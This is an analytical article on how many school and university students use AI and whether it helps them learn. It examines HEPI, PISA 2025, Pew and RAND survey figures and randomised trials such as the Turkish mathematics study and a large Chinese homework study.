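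The rise from 53% to 88% is too large for one new answer option to explain. The share who had AI explain concepts to them, an option in both years, rose from 36% to 58%. HEPI changed its polling organisation between these two editions, so part of the increase could come from a sample of students who were keener on technology. But the share who used tools such as Grammarly to edit their writing barely rose, from 37% to 39%, while the share who generated text with tools such as ChatGPT rose from 30% to 64%. A keener sample would probably have used both kinds of tool more, so most of the rise was probably real.

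The rise from 88% to 94% is less certain. The 2026 survey added searching the internet to its list of AI uses, and 36% of students chose it. If 6% of all students chose only that answer, it would account for the whole increase. The shares choosing answers offered in both years barely changed: explaining concepts went from 58% to 61%, summarising articles went from 47% to 49%, and suggesting research ideas stayed at 40%.

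The share of students who included AI-generated text directly in their work rose from 8% in 2025 to 12% in 2026. The 8% is the figure Stephenson and Armstrong give for 2025. The summary of the 2025 edition gives 18%, but in the main text Freeman gives that figure for text that students had generated with AI and then edited. Comparing the 18% with the 12% would wrongly suggest a fall.

The word "ever" could also produce a rise by itself, because a student who has done something once must answer yes in every later year. Assuming three-year degrees with equal intakes, the average student had been at university with ChatGPT available for about 0.7 years in November 2023, 1.2 years in December 2024 and 1.25 years in December 2025. If students had started submitting AI text at a constant rate, the share who had ever done so would have risen from 3% in 2023 to about 5% in both 2024 and 2025. The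 actual figures were 8% and 12%, so either the practice has spread or students have become more willing to admit it.

### Which changes are larger than chance

HEPI gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for each edition. For the 2026 edition, the margin falls to 1.3 points for a share of 95% and 2.0 points for a share of 12%.

A change between two years has a wider margin than either figure, because chance affects both samples. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ from samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, it is

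$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

The results, in percentage points, are:

| Measure | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Margin | Change, 2025 to 2026 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | +26 | 3.1 | +3 | 2.1 |
| Use in assessed work | +35 | 3.4 | +6 | 2.4 |
| AI text placed directly in assessed work | +5 | 1.9 | +4 | 2.6 |
| AI explains concepts, for assessed work | +22 | 4.0 | +3 | 4.2 |
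| Generating text, for any purpose | +34 | 3.9 | −8 | 4.2 |

Every change in the table exceeds its margin of error except the last rise in using AI to explain concepts. The three-point rise in any use of AI exceeds its margin only narrowly, and because HEPI rounds its percentages, the true difference between the two samples could be as small as two points. The samples were also not random.

### When almost everyone says yes

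The share of students reporting any use of AI is already 95%, so it can rise by only five more points. To detect an increase from 95% to 96%, HEPI would need about 3,300 respondents in each year, three times as many as it has now. Even then, the most important changes would not show up in this figure, because a student who asked ChatGPT one question in 2024 and consults it for every essay in 2026 counts as a user in both years.

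How often students use AI, and for what, is therefore more informative. Stephenson and Armstrong asked how often students use AI to find and understand traditional sources, such as textbooks and lecture notes. 18% said daily, 53% weekly, 20% monthly, 3% yearly and 7% never. Asked how they combine AI with those sources, 37% said they relied more on AI, 34% more on traditional sources, and 29% on both equally. The 34% includes students who said they rarely use generative AI, who made up 13% of all students, although only 5% of all students had used no AI at all that year. Both questions were new in 2026, so they can't show a trend until HEPI repeats them.

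Fewer students said they used AI to generate text in 2026 than in 2025. Stephenson and Armstrong think this may be because students are turning to more specialised tools. Another possibility is that students who use ChatGPT to explain or search for things no longer think of this as "generating text".

The share of students who consider it acceptable to put AI text directly into assessed work rose from 3% to 6% and then to 15%, while the share who consider it acceptable to have AI explain concepts fell from 66% to 63% and then to 58%. In the last year, acceptance of using AI text directly changed more than the practice itself.

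### Who answers, and a survey that found 70%

Savanta surveys students who have joined its panel. It recruits them through social media, online communities, publishing networks and partners such as UCAS, according to HEPI's larger survey of student life, *Student Academic Experience Survey 2026* (Neves, Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026). The panel has more than 25,000 members, about 1.4% of the UK's 1.79 million full-time undergraduates. HEPI weights the answers by traits such as gender, institution type and year of study, but not by attitudes to AI. The panel in the Dartmouth survey was not weighted by attitudes to AI either.

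A larger British survey, by researchers at Edinburgh Napier University, found much lower use. It collected over 7,000 responses, and 30% of these students did not use generative AI for work, study or personal life. Gow and Illingworth (2026), in *It is a temptation to get it to do the work…*, contrast this with the 92% that HEPI reported in 2025, a figure they say the media repeatedly quote. Times Higher Education later reported that 32% of more than 6,000 students at seven universities did not use AI for their studies.

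The wording may explain part of the gap. HEPI gives students a list of tasks and asks which they have used AI for that academic year, which can remind them of a single occasion. Someone who tried ChatGPT once that autumn and disliked it would tick an item but could fairly say that they don't use AI. The two surveys also seem to have reached different kinds of students. More than half of the Napier respondents said that ethical and environmental concerns discouraged them from using generative AI, while 23% of HEPI's respondents named AI's environmental impact. Neither sample was random, so the share of British students who have used AI at all could be well below 95%.

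### Differences by sex, subject and background

In the 2024 edition, 57% of men and 49% of women used generative AI for assessed work. Fear of punishment may be part of the reason for the gap. In 2025, 59% of women said the risk of being accused of cheating put them off, compared with 45% of men. Men more often wanted to improve their AI skills (36%, compared with 22% of women). Freeman attributes some of the difference to men being more likely to study subjects such as computing.

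Stephenson and Armstrong write that the gap between men and women has narrowed, but any such gap has to narrow as overall use approaches 100%. If 94% of students use AI for assessed work and half of all students are women, the gap can't exceed 12 points, with every man and 88% of women using it. *Trained to stop learning* (2026), a survey of 1,055 students by the British higher education news site Wonkhe, found a gap of more than 20 points, which remained after controlling for other factors. A gap that wide is possible only if no more than 90% of students overall use AI. Wonkhe recruited through student unions at 52 universities and colleges, so its respondents may differ from Savanta's.

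The clearest differences by subject are in attitudes. In 2026, 25% of arts and humanities students thought that AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject, compared with 46% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The shares who said that their teachers help them develop AI skills for their careers were 26% and 53%. Among arts and humanities students, 59% agreed that AI skills are essential and 21% disagreed, although one sentence in the 2026 edition gives the impression that only 21% agreed.

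HEPI has measured social background in different ways. In 2024, Freeman grouped students by how many young people in their home area go to university. AI use for assessed work was 58% among students from the areas where the most go and 51% among those from the areas where the fewest go. By ethnicity, use ranged from 66% among Asian students to 48% among White students.

In 2025 he grouped students by the occupation of the household's main earner instead, and wrote that the digital divide appeared to have widened. But under the new grouping, 10% of students from higher-grade households and 14% of the others had used AI in none of the listed ways for assessed work, a gap of only about four points. The two groupings aren't comparable, so the figures can't show whether the divide widened or narrowed.

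The differences are larger for particular tools. In 2026, 59% of students from higher-grade households generated text with AI, compared with 51% of other students. For coding and for data analysis, the figures were about 20% and 13%. Stephenson and Armstrong point out that cost may not be the main reason, because ChatGPT has a free version.

### What students say they gain and lose

Students most often said that improving their work (47%) and saving time (45%) made them more likely to use AI, followed by instant support (38%). The share citing saving time fell from 51% the year before, a drop larger than the margin of error. Students were evenly split on whether they learn more with AI, though only experiments can test these opinions. When asked what makes them more likely to use AI, 19% chose "I learn more if I use AI than if I don't", and when asked what makes them less likely to use it,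 20% said they would learn more without it.

Overall, 49% said AI had made their student experience better, 16% said worse and 35% saw no significant effect. Positive students wrote about understanding difficult concepts, finishing work sooner and getting help at any hour. One student wrote, "I'm not using my brain at all," and others complained about harder assessments, fear of false accusations, and classmates who got better marks for work they hadn't done themselves.

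The risk of being accused of cheating remained the most common deterrent, but the share of students who named it fell from 53% to 42%. Concern about false results fell further, from 51% to 35%. Students may trust newer models more or have grown used to checking the answers.

In Wonkhe's survey, 38% of respondents said they sometimes submit work that they couldn't fully explain without going back to their sources, and 59% said they worry that AI could reduce their critical thinking. AI alone doesn't explain the first figure. Features of the assessments predicted this lack of understanding better than AI use did, and students in the focus groups remembered classmates who submitted such work before ChatGPT existed.

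### What universities provide, and what Kortext sells

The share of students who say their university provides AI tools rose from 9% in 2024 to 38% in 2026. The 2025 figure is 26% in Freeman and 23% in Stephenson and Armstrong, and the rise to 38% is much larger than chance would explain from either figure. Students most often named ChatGPT as the tool provided, and some may have meant only that their university allows the free version. In the Napier survey, 60% mostly used their own free tools, and fewer than 20% paid for a subscription.

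Support with AI skills is harder to track because HEPI changed its question. In 2025, 36% said their *institution* had given them support to improve their AI skills. In 2026, 48% said *lecturers and other teaching staff* helped them develop AI skills for their future careers. Some of that difference may come from the new wording. A larger share of students (68%) considered such skills essential.

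In 2025, 80% of students said their university had a clear policy on AI in assessments. Yet two in five UK universities have no AI policy that students or parents can easily find online, according to EdCentral's *New HEPI Policy Note ‘What UK university AI policies actually do’*. Both findings can be true if students hear the rules from their lecturers.

Kortext has a direct interest in universities buying AI tools. The 2024 edition carried a notice for the newly launched Kortext Premium, and both that edition and the 2026 one recommend that universities give students access to useful AI tools. But HEPI also reported a result that does not help Kortext, a fall from 53% to 50% in the share of students who want their university to provide such tools.

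Kortext appears in the questionnaire as the example for summarising, taking notes on or quizzing university textbooks. In 2026, 38% of students ticked that answer, but the figure doesn't show how many use Kortext, because anyone who had pasted a chapter into ChatGPT could also have ticked it.

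## School pupils in representative samples

Surveys of randomly selected pupils also find that most use AI for schoolwork, but their figures are lower than those in the July 2026 headlines. The average for 15-year-olds in OECD countries is 86%. In the United States, just over half of teenagers had used a chatbot for schoolwork by autumn 2025.

The 86% comes from the 2025 round of PISA, an international test run by the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The OECD published the results on 8 September 2026. More than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies took part, representing around 33 million 15-year-olds, according to the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026). Besides the two-hour test, pupils spent about 35 minutes on a questionnaire, which asked about AI for the first time.

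### How PISA selects pupils

PISA draws its sample in two stages. The organisers first draw schools at random from a national list, giving a school with 200 fifteen-year-olds twice the chance of a school with 100. They then draw about the same number of 15-year-olds at each selected school. A large school is more likely to enter the sample, but each of its pupils then has a smaller chance of selection. These two effects cancel out. If a country has *N* pupils of that age, and the organisers draw *a* schools and *b* pupils at each, the chance of selection for a pupil at a school with *M* such pupils is

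$$\frac{aM}{N}\times\frac{b}{M}=\frac{ab}{N}$$

The size of the school, *M*, cancels out, so every pupil has the same chance of being included. In practice, very small schools, refusals and absences make the chances unequal, and the organisers correct for this with weights.

In Costa Rica, for example, 6,881 pupils in 202 schools completed the assessment, representing about 54,300 pupils, according to an OECD country note. That is 34 pupils per school, compared with about 160 in the Bulgarian national study. Assuming the same within-school correlation as for Bulgaria (0.05), the design effect is 2.7. The Costa Rican sample is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 2,600 pupils, while the larger Bulgarian sample is equivalent to one of about 1,100.

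Randomly selected schools and pupils can refuse to take part, and the OECD puts an asterisk beside countries that missed one or more of its sampling standards, including Canada, the Netherlands and New Zealand. PISA also leaves out teenagers who are not at school. The Costa Rican sample represents an estimated 73% of the country's 15-year-olds.

### How many 15-year-olds use AI

The OECD asked pupils how often they use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT for four purposes in their schoolwork. The answers ranged from "never or almost never" to "every day or almost every day". These are the shares who do each at least once a week:

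| Purpose | OECD average | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|
| To help me learn | 46% | 50% |
| Preliminary research on a new topic | 31% | 40% |
| Summarising a text they had to read | 30% | 37% |
| Drafting text for writing assignments | 29% | 34% |

The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that, on average, 14% of pupils answered "never or almost never" for all four purposes. The other 86% are the closest equivalent to "any use" in other surveys, and include pupils who use AI only once or twice a year. About one pupil in five uses AI almost every day. The OECD average counts each member country equally, so a country with many respondents can't dominate it the way Latin America dominated the Digital Education Council's 88%.

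The share of pupils who do not use AI for schoolwork ranged from 4% in Vietnam to almost 40% in Japan, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). Near-universal use therefore does occur in a representative sample, but use varies widely between countries.

A country's position also depends on what pupils use AI for. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research (2026) reported that 58% of pupils in Estonia use chatbots at least weekly to support their learning, well above the average, but that they summarise texts and draft assignments with AI significantly less often than pupils elsewhere. The OECD combines the four answers into one index and describes Estonia as a country where pupils use AI less frequently.

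### Bulgaria and Jamaica

Bulgaria took part in PISA 2025, but the OECD's discussion of AI use gives no Bulgarian figure to compare with the national study's 95%. The shares for individual countries are in a separate data table. If the Bulgarian share in PISA were also 95%, Bulgaria would rank close to Vietnam, at the top of the international range.

Even an exact PISA figure would need some allowance for differences between the surveys. Most European countries held the PISA test in spring 2025, more than half a year before the national study began, which should make PISA's figure lower. The wording of the answers should also lower it. A pupil who had tried ChatGPT once could fairly tick "never or almost never" in PISA, but in the Bulgarian questionnaire "never" would have been untrue, and the next answer was "sometimes". PISA also covers a single age group, while a quarter of the pupils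 in the national study were under 14. This probably makes PISA's figure higher, because younger pupils tend to use AI less.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has a figure that is harder to reconcile with the 95%. Half of Bulgarians aged 16 to 24 used generative AI in 2025, compared with 63.8% across the EU, according to BTA's *Half of 16-to-24-Year-Olds in Bulgaria Use Generative AI Tools*. This covers use for any purpose. Suppose the nine years of age from 16 to 24 are equally large groups, and 95% of those aged 16 to 18 used AI. Then the share *x* among those aged 19 to 24 must satisfy

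$$\frac{3\times 95+6x}{9}=50 \quad\text{so}\quad x=27.5$$

Many Bulgarians aged 19 to 24 are university students, so a rate of 27.5% is hard to believe. Use probably grew between the two surveys, and some people may not have recognised the term "generative AI". But the gap is so large that the national share of pupils using AI in 2025 was probably well below 95%.

The OECD's discussion of AI contains no figure for Jamaica either. Jamaica first took part in PISA in 2022, according to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Results (Volume I and II)*, and that round didn't ask about AI. The University of Technology's figure of 96% for secondary students therefore can't be checked against PISA.

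### AI use and test scores

The Star reported that pupils who have AI draft their writing assignments every day or almost every day scored 481 points in the PISA science test, compared with 509 for those who never or almost never do. The 28-point gap is as large as the one between pupils who believe intelligence can grow with effort and those who believe it is fixed.

The results depend on what pupils use AI for. For summarising, research and drafting, non-users tended to do best. Among users, those who had AI summarise texts or do preliminary research between once a month and twice a week did better than those who did so less often or daily. For AI used "to help me learn", weekly users scored about the same as non-users once the OECD had accounted for family background, while daily and occasional users scored lower.

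Occasional users score below both non-users and weekly users. This suggests that the groups also differ in ways other than AI use, because if each use simply harmed learning a little, occasional users should score between the other two groups.

Family background is one such difference, but it can't explain why non-users do better, because non-users tend to come from poorer families, and pupils from poorer families usually score lower. Differences in ability or study habits are a more likely explanation. Pupils who find writing difficult have more reason to hand it over to a chatbot, and they would probably have scored lower in science even without AI.

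An invented example shows how far this could go. Suppose AI has no effect on learning, and take 100 strong pupils who average 530 points and 100 weaker ones who average 460. Thirty of the strong pupils and 70 of the weaker ones have AI draft their texts every day, and the rest never do. The averages are then

$$0.3\times 530+0.7\times 460=481 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.7\times 530+0.3\times 460=509$$

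for daily users and non-users respectively. These are exactly the scores that The Star reported, although in the example AI did nothing to anyone's score.

Any harm from daily use could also be larger than the gap in scores. Daily users of AI reported more curiosity than other pupils, and curious pupils tend to score higher, so daily users might have scored above average without AI. Each pupil took the test once, so there are no earlier scores to compare. The OECD writes that the results don't necessarily imply that AI lowers scores and may reflect who adopts it and how they use it.

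Trends over time don't settle the matter either. Across the OECD, average science results held steady between 2022 and 2025, when chatbots came into use, while reading and mathematics fell sharply. In Bulgaria, the share of 15-year-olds below the basic level in reading was 41% in 2015, 53% in 2022 and more than 58% in 2025, according to BNT's *Decline in Bulgaria's PISA scores*. The share rose by about 1.7 percentage points a year both before and after ChatGPT appeared. AI could still have contributed to the later rise, but something else was already pushing results down.

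In PISA, about six in ten pupils said they had been set tasks in class that involved assessing the quality of AI-generated information. Among these pupils, those who used AI at least weekly to help them learn did slightly better than both non-users and less frequent users. But better-off pupils get such lessons more often, and once the OECD accounted for the background of pupils and schools, it found no link on average between the lessons themselves and science scores.

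Other institutions have been less careful than the OECD. The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026) summarises experiments in which students learned more when they engaged constructively with AI and less when they copied its answers. It then states that PISA 2025 "confirmed" this finding. The PISA results are consistent with the experiments but can't confirm a causal claim, and none of the four questions asked whether pupils had thought about the answers they received.

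*Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) examined whether ChatGPT affected test scores in American high schools. It used the fall in ChatGPT activity during the summer holidays of 2023 and 2024 to identify areas where students used it heavily for school, and found no meaningful effect on average scores in either direction. Experiments that give AI to some students and withhold it from others test for an effect more directly.

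### American teenagers

PISA also covers the United States, but Schleicher (2026) urges particular caution with the American questionnaire results in *PISA 2025*. Two other survey series are a better guide to AI use there.

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, surveys teenagers aged 13 to 17. It reaches them through parents who belong to a panel recruited mainly by drawing home addresses at random, so teenagers can't sign themselves up. In its latest survey, from 25 September to 9 October 2025, Pew asked teenagers whether they had *ever* used AI chatbots for various purposes. Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 54% had used them for help with schoolwork, the second most common purpose after searching for information (57%).

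Pew also asked teenagers how much of their schoolwork they do with a chatbot's help. According to CSBA's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*, 10% said all or most of it, 21% said some, 23% said a little, and 45% had not used chatbots for schoolwork. The first three groups make up the 54% who had, so more than two fifths of those users do only a little of their schoolwork with AI.

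RAND, an American research institute, asks young people about AI and homework through its American Youth Panel, which eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026) describes as nationally representative. The latest results, which Schwartz and Diliberti (2026), in *More Students Use AI for Homework*, published in March, come from 1,214 people aged 12 to 29. Across middle school, high school and college, the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December. Pupils at school accounted for most of the increase:

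| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Ages 13 to 17 | ChatGPT for schoolwork | 2023 | 13% |
| Pew | Ages 13 to 17 | ChatGPT for schoolwork | 2024 | 26% |
| Pew | Ages 13 to 17 | Any chatbot for help with schoolwork | Autumn 2025 | 54% |
| RAND | Middle school | AI for homework | May 2025 | 30% |
| RAND | Middle school | AI for homework | December 2025 | 46% |
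| RAND | High school | AI for homework | May 2025 | 49% |
| RAND | High school | AI for homework | December 2025 | 63% |

Pew's figure doubled in each of the last two years, but the second increase is less reliable than the first because the question changed. Pew asked only about ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, as The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) noted for 2024, and about chatbots in general in 2025. A pupil who had used only Gemini or Copilot for schoolwork would have answered no in 2024 and yes in 2025, so some of the rise from 26% to 54% comes from the change in wording.

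Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain RAND's increases. If about 400 high school pupils answered each time, and both groups were simple random samples, the margin of error for the change would be around 7 points, half of the 14-point rise.

Pew's and RAND's figures also agree. Most 13-year-olds are in middle school and most 14- to 17-year-olds are in high school, so a group like Pew's has roughly one middle school pupil for every four in high school. Weighting RAND's figures in that proportion gives 45% for May and 60% for December. If use rose steadily between those months, it would have been about 55% in early October, almost exactly what Pew found. The two organisations used different questions and panels, so they are unlikely to have made the same mistake by chance, though both rely on young people's self-reports.

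Education Week (2026) describes two more recent surveys as nationally representative and reports that most teenagers use AI for schoolwork. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for the non-profit Common Sense Media between 30 April and 14 May 2026. Another non-profit, Britebound, surveyed 3,000 secondary pupils aged 13 to 18 in October and November 2025. The phrase "nationally representative" needs checking, because survey companies use it for both random samples and weighted samples of volunteers.

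### Why the figures are lower

Part of the reason is self-selection, described earlier for the Bulgarian schools, which tends to raise figures from volunteer samples. PISA's organisers select schools whether or not the head cares about AI, and most of the questionnaire is about other things. Pew's teenagers were also on the survey list before anyone asked them about chatbots.

But sampling can't be the whole explanation, because PISA also uses random samples and its average of 86% is much closer to the Bulgarian figure of 95% than to Pew's 54%. Timing doesn't explain the gap between PISA and Pew either, since teenagers' use of AI was rising and most countries tested their pupils before Pew's fieldwork.

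The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference between the surveys. The OECD gave pupils four chances to report some use, including the broad "to help me learn", and counted use as rare as once or twice a year. A girl who has twice asked ChatGPT to explain photosynthesis before a test is a user in PISA, but if Pew asked how much of her schoolwork she does with a chatbot's help, she might well say none, since she did all her assignments herself. RAND's figures are for homework, so they leave out AI used in class and perhaps for revision.

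A larger gap within the United States may have the same explanation. College Board found that 84% of high school students used generative AI for schoolwork by the middle of 2025, while RAND found 49% using AI for homework in May. The difference between schoolwork and homework could explain some of the 35-point gap, but the rest probably comes from who answered and how each survey described AI use.

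Pupils' ages also affect the results. RAND found that AI use was 17 percentage points lower in middle school than in high school in December, so a survey that includes 12- and 13-year-olds will show a lower figure than one limited to older teenagers. Some of the gap between PISA and the American surveys may also reflect real differences between countries, as the Digital Education Council's regional figures for universities suggest.

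The American figures may also be too low. Parents know that their children are taking part in Pew's survey, and some teenagers may answer with a parent nearby. In RAND's survey, only 9% of middle school pupils and 7% of high school pupils said their schools permit them to use AI for homework, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. The others had either a rule against it or no clear permission. Random sampling prevents enthusiasts from being overrepresented, but it doesn't make pupils who break the rules more likely to admit it.

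## Does using AI help students learn?

Surveys can show how many students use AI, but not how much those students would have learned without it. Daily users tended to score lower in science in the PISA results, but even these results can't separate the effect of AI from other differences between pupils. A *randomised controlled trial* can isolate that effect. Researchers decide by lottery which students get AI, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance, and then compare how well the students do on a test taken without AI.

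Dozens of such trials now exist. Students generally learned more when AI explained material or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

### The Stanford review

That is the main result of the Stanford AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues ("K-12" is the American term for primary and secondary school). The review came out in November, and Schwartz (2026) covered it for Education Week that month in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*

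The hub keeps a collection of research on AI in education, which held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026. Of these, 52 met its standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Twenty were already in the first edition of the review, published in March. The other 32 came from papers published since October 2025:

| Stage of selection | Papers |
|---|---|
| Added to the collection | 868 |
| Randomised trials or quasi-experiments | 201 |
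| Sent to human reviewers after a first screening by a language model | 97 |
| Met the standard | 32 |

A *quasi-experiment* compares groups that were not randomly assigned and uses statistics to make the comparison fairer. At least two researchers reviewed each paper behind the key findings, using criteria from the What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's guide to judging education research.

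The 52 papers make up only 3% of the collection, mainly because most of the others, such as surveys, interviews and reviews of other research, were not designed to measure an effect. Among the newer papers that were, about one in six met the standard.

Walker and colleagues are cautious about their main result because the trials involved different tools, tasks and kinds of students, which makes it hard to tell whether the way students used AI explains why the results varied. Most of the evidence comes from universities, and only five of the 28 new studies of students took place in American schools. The review still doesn't show whether gains last or which students benefit most. The hub collects mainly from one preprint server, so it can miss research published elsewhere, including the large Chinese study discussed below.

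Other summaries cover more studies but are less reliable. A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies into one average. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reported on an audit that found serious flaws in meta-analyses of AI in education, all of which favoured AI. The National Education Policy Center described similar doubts about almost 70 meta-analyses examined by František Bartoš and his coauthors.

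The economist David Deming is more hopeful than the Stanford team. For *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026), he read 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. This kind of count gives an experiment with 24 students the same weight as one with 7,000.

Deming also checked whether researchers had been hiding unfavourable results. He could confirm that plans for 14 of the 75 studies were published in advance. Of those 14, 9 (64%) had positive results, compared with 65% of all 75. But with only 14 studies, the margin of error is about 25 points, so the similarity is weak evidence that unfavourable results weren't hidden. Both figures also leave out any study whose plan was registered but whose results were never released.

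### The trial with mathematics students in Turkey

The best-known evidence that AI can harm learning comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The trial involved nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Its four 90-minute sessions, held over one semester, covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum in each of three grades.

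In each session, students first solved practice problems on material they had already studied in class. All could use their notes and textbook, and two of the three groups also had a chatbot. They then took an exam without any help.

| Group | Extra help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | – | – |
| GPT Base | A chatbot similar to ordinary ChatGPT | 48% higher | 17% lower |
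| GPT Tutor | A chatbot with guidance from teachers, which withheld answers | 127% higher | About the same |

These percentages are relative to the average of the group without AI. If that group had averaged 50 marks out of 100 in the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged 41.5. On the practice problems, the GPT Tutor group scored 2.27 times as much as the group without AI. Since the maximum score is 100%, the group without AI averaged at most 44%, so the problems must have been hard for students working alone.

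Bastani and colleagues attribute the lower exam scores to students using GPT Base as a "crutch". The chat records showed that they often asked for a solution and copied it. GPT-4, the model behind both chatbots, sometimes got the mathematics wrong, and students copied those answers too, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students with GPT Tutor more often asked for help with a step or tried an answer themselves.

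Because a lottery decided who got which chatbot, the 17% loss is strong evidence that GPT Base harmed learning in these sessions. However, all the students attended one school, and they took the exam straight after the practice, so the trial measured what they learned in a single session. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the teachers' guidance and withheld answers, so the trial can't show which difference prevented the loss.

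GPT Tutor's result also suggests that higher homework marks don't always mean students have learned more. Students who used it did more than twice as well in practice as classmates who had only a textbook, but no better in the exam.

### What newer models have changed

Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Students who copy from the newer models will hand in fewer wrong answers, but they still skip the practice. None of the 32 newer studies in the Stanford review repeats all three conditions of the Turkish study with a newer model, though several test part of the question.

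Walker and colleagues report that Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5. Some students immediately received the correct answer with an explanation, while others first got encouragement and hints. Those who saw the answer immediately did better on the later test. These students had already worked on the tasks, whereas those in the Turkish study could ask for the solution before trying anything, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

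Google and the organisation Fab AI tested Gemini's Guided Learning mode with 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8 in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers used it in half of their mathematics lessons. Pupils worked in pairs towards goals set by the teacher and then discussed the work as a class. Their scores rose by 0.26 *standard deviations* compared with those of pupils who had ordinary lessons. The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. On a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

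That is a substantial gain for eight weeks, but it can't be credited to Gemini alone, because the pair work and discussions may have helped too. Google also has an interest in the result. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most.

A much larger American trial was less encouraging. Oreopoulos and colleagues studied 6,997 pupils in grades 6 to 8 at 20 schools, who all practised mathematics on the same online platform. Some also had an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. The tutor slowed them down, so they completed fewer questions, and it did not improve their overall results on a later test. It helped only pupils who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, and only on one item they had practised.

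The comparison groups may explain part of the difference. In Sierra Leone, AI replaced ordinary lessons, while the American pupils without a tutor already had software for practising mathematics.

An AI tutor can even lower results if students stop doing other things that help them learn. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) discusses a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large American public university. Access to an AI tutor built into the course lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. Activity on the university's learning platform fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that the tutor displaced existing learning activities. But the trial had only 30 instructors, so differences between classes could have affected the result more than you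 would expect from the number of students.

### The Chinese study reported in August 2026

In a study of about 27,000 Chinese pupils, homework marks rose and exam marks fell after the pupils started using AI. The Economist published charts from the study on 18 August 2026. In *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, Riley (2026) identifies the study as a June 2026 working paper, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026).

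The three economists studied 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked them when they had first used generative AI, and around 80% had already used it. The bureau also supplied up to three school years of exam results and homework records, including the time between opening and submitting each assignment.

Nobody assigned AI by lottery, so Strömberg and colleagues used a method known as *difference-in-differences*. It compares the change in AI users' marks with the change in the marks of pupils who never used AI:

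$$\text{effect} = (\text{users after} - \text{users before}) - (\text{non-users after} - \text{non-users before})$$

For instance, if users' marks fell from 100 to 79 while non-users' marks fell from 100 to 99, the estimated effect would be −20. The method allows the two groups to start at different levels, but assumes that their marks would have changed by the same amount if nobody had used AI.

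By this estimate, six to ten months after pupils started using AI, their homework marks were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and their marks in monthly exams without AI were 20% lower. The time they spent on an assignment fell from 64 to about 45 minutes.

The paper's best-known figures are falls of 18% in the college entrance exam and 24% in the high school entrance exam, but these apply only to pupils who had used AI for at least two years. The average fall among all users was about 7% in both exams. Riley mistakenly describes the 24% as the fall in "overall student performance".

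Several results support the idea that AI caused the losses. Before the users started, their marks were almost identical to those of non-users and moved in parallel with them. County-wide exams showed a similar fall of 23%, so teachers setting easier or harder tests can't explain it. Pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, while those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%.

The losses were also concentrated among pupils who finished their homework unusually fast. After more than five months of use, 81% of users took less than 50 minutes per assignment, which Strömberg and colleagues treat as a sign that AI was doing the work. Users who spent as long as non-users got similar exam marks to them. But pupils chose how long to spend, so this doesn't prove that slowing down the fast users would restore their marks.

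The size of the effect is harder to accept. The 20% fall in the monthly average was equal to 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 8th. The figure is this large partly because averaging seven to nine subjects narrows the spread between pupils. In mathematics alone, the fall was 0.84 standard deviations, enough to move the same pupil to about the 20th percentile. That is still very large by the standards of education research, especially since the time saved on homework was only 5% to 6% of weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that homework is an unusually effective way to learn, and that these pupils probably used AI for other schoolwork too.

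Something else may have both lowered pupils' marks and led them to use AI, such as parents leaving home to find work, an example Gabriel Demombynes gives in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*. He expects such shocks to explain little of the result, because only five non-users in the sample ever had a comparable fall in marks.

The starting dates are a more serious problem. Pupils reported them themselves, in some cases nearly three years later. Teachers told them to check when they had registered for each tool, but nobody verified that they did. The estimated loss was largest, about 25%, among the earliest users, and one group in the analysis supposedly started in October 2022. ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November 2022, and Doubao, one of the most popular tools in the county, did not come out until August 2023, so it is unclear which AI tool could have done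 these pupils' homework in October 2022. If they misremembered when they started, their marks should not have begun falling just after the date they gave.

The homework times are also surprising. More than half of AI users finished assignments faster than any of the roughly 5,000 pupils who said they had never used AI. Students often conceal their AI use, so some of those pupils should have had equally fast times.

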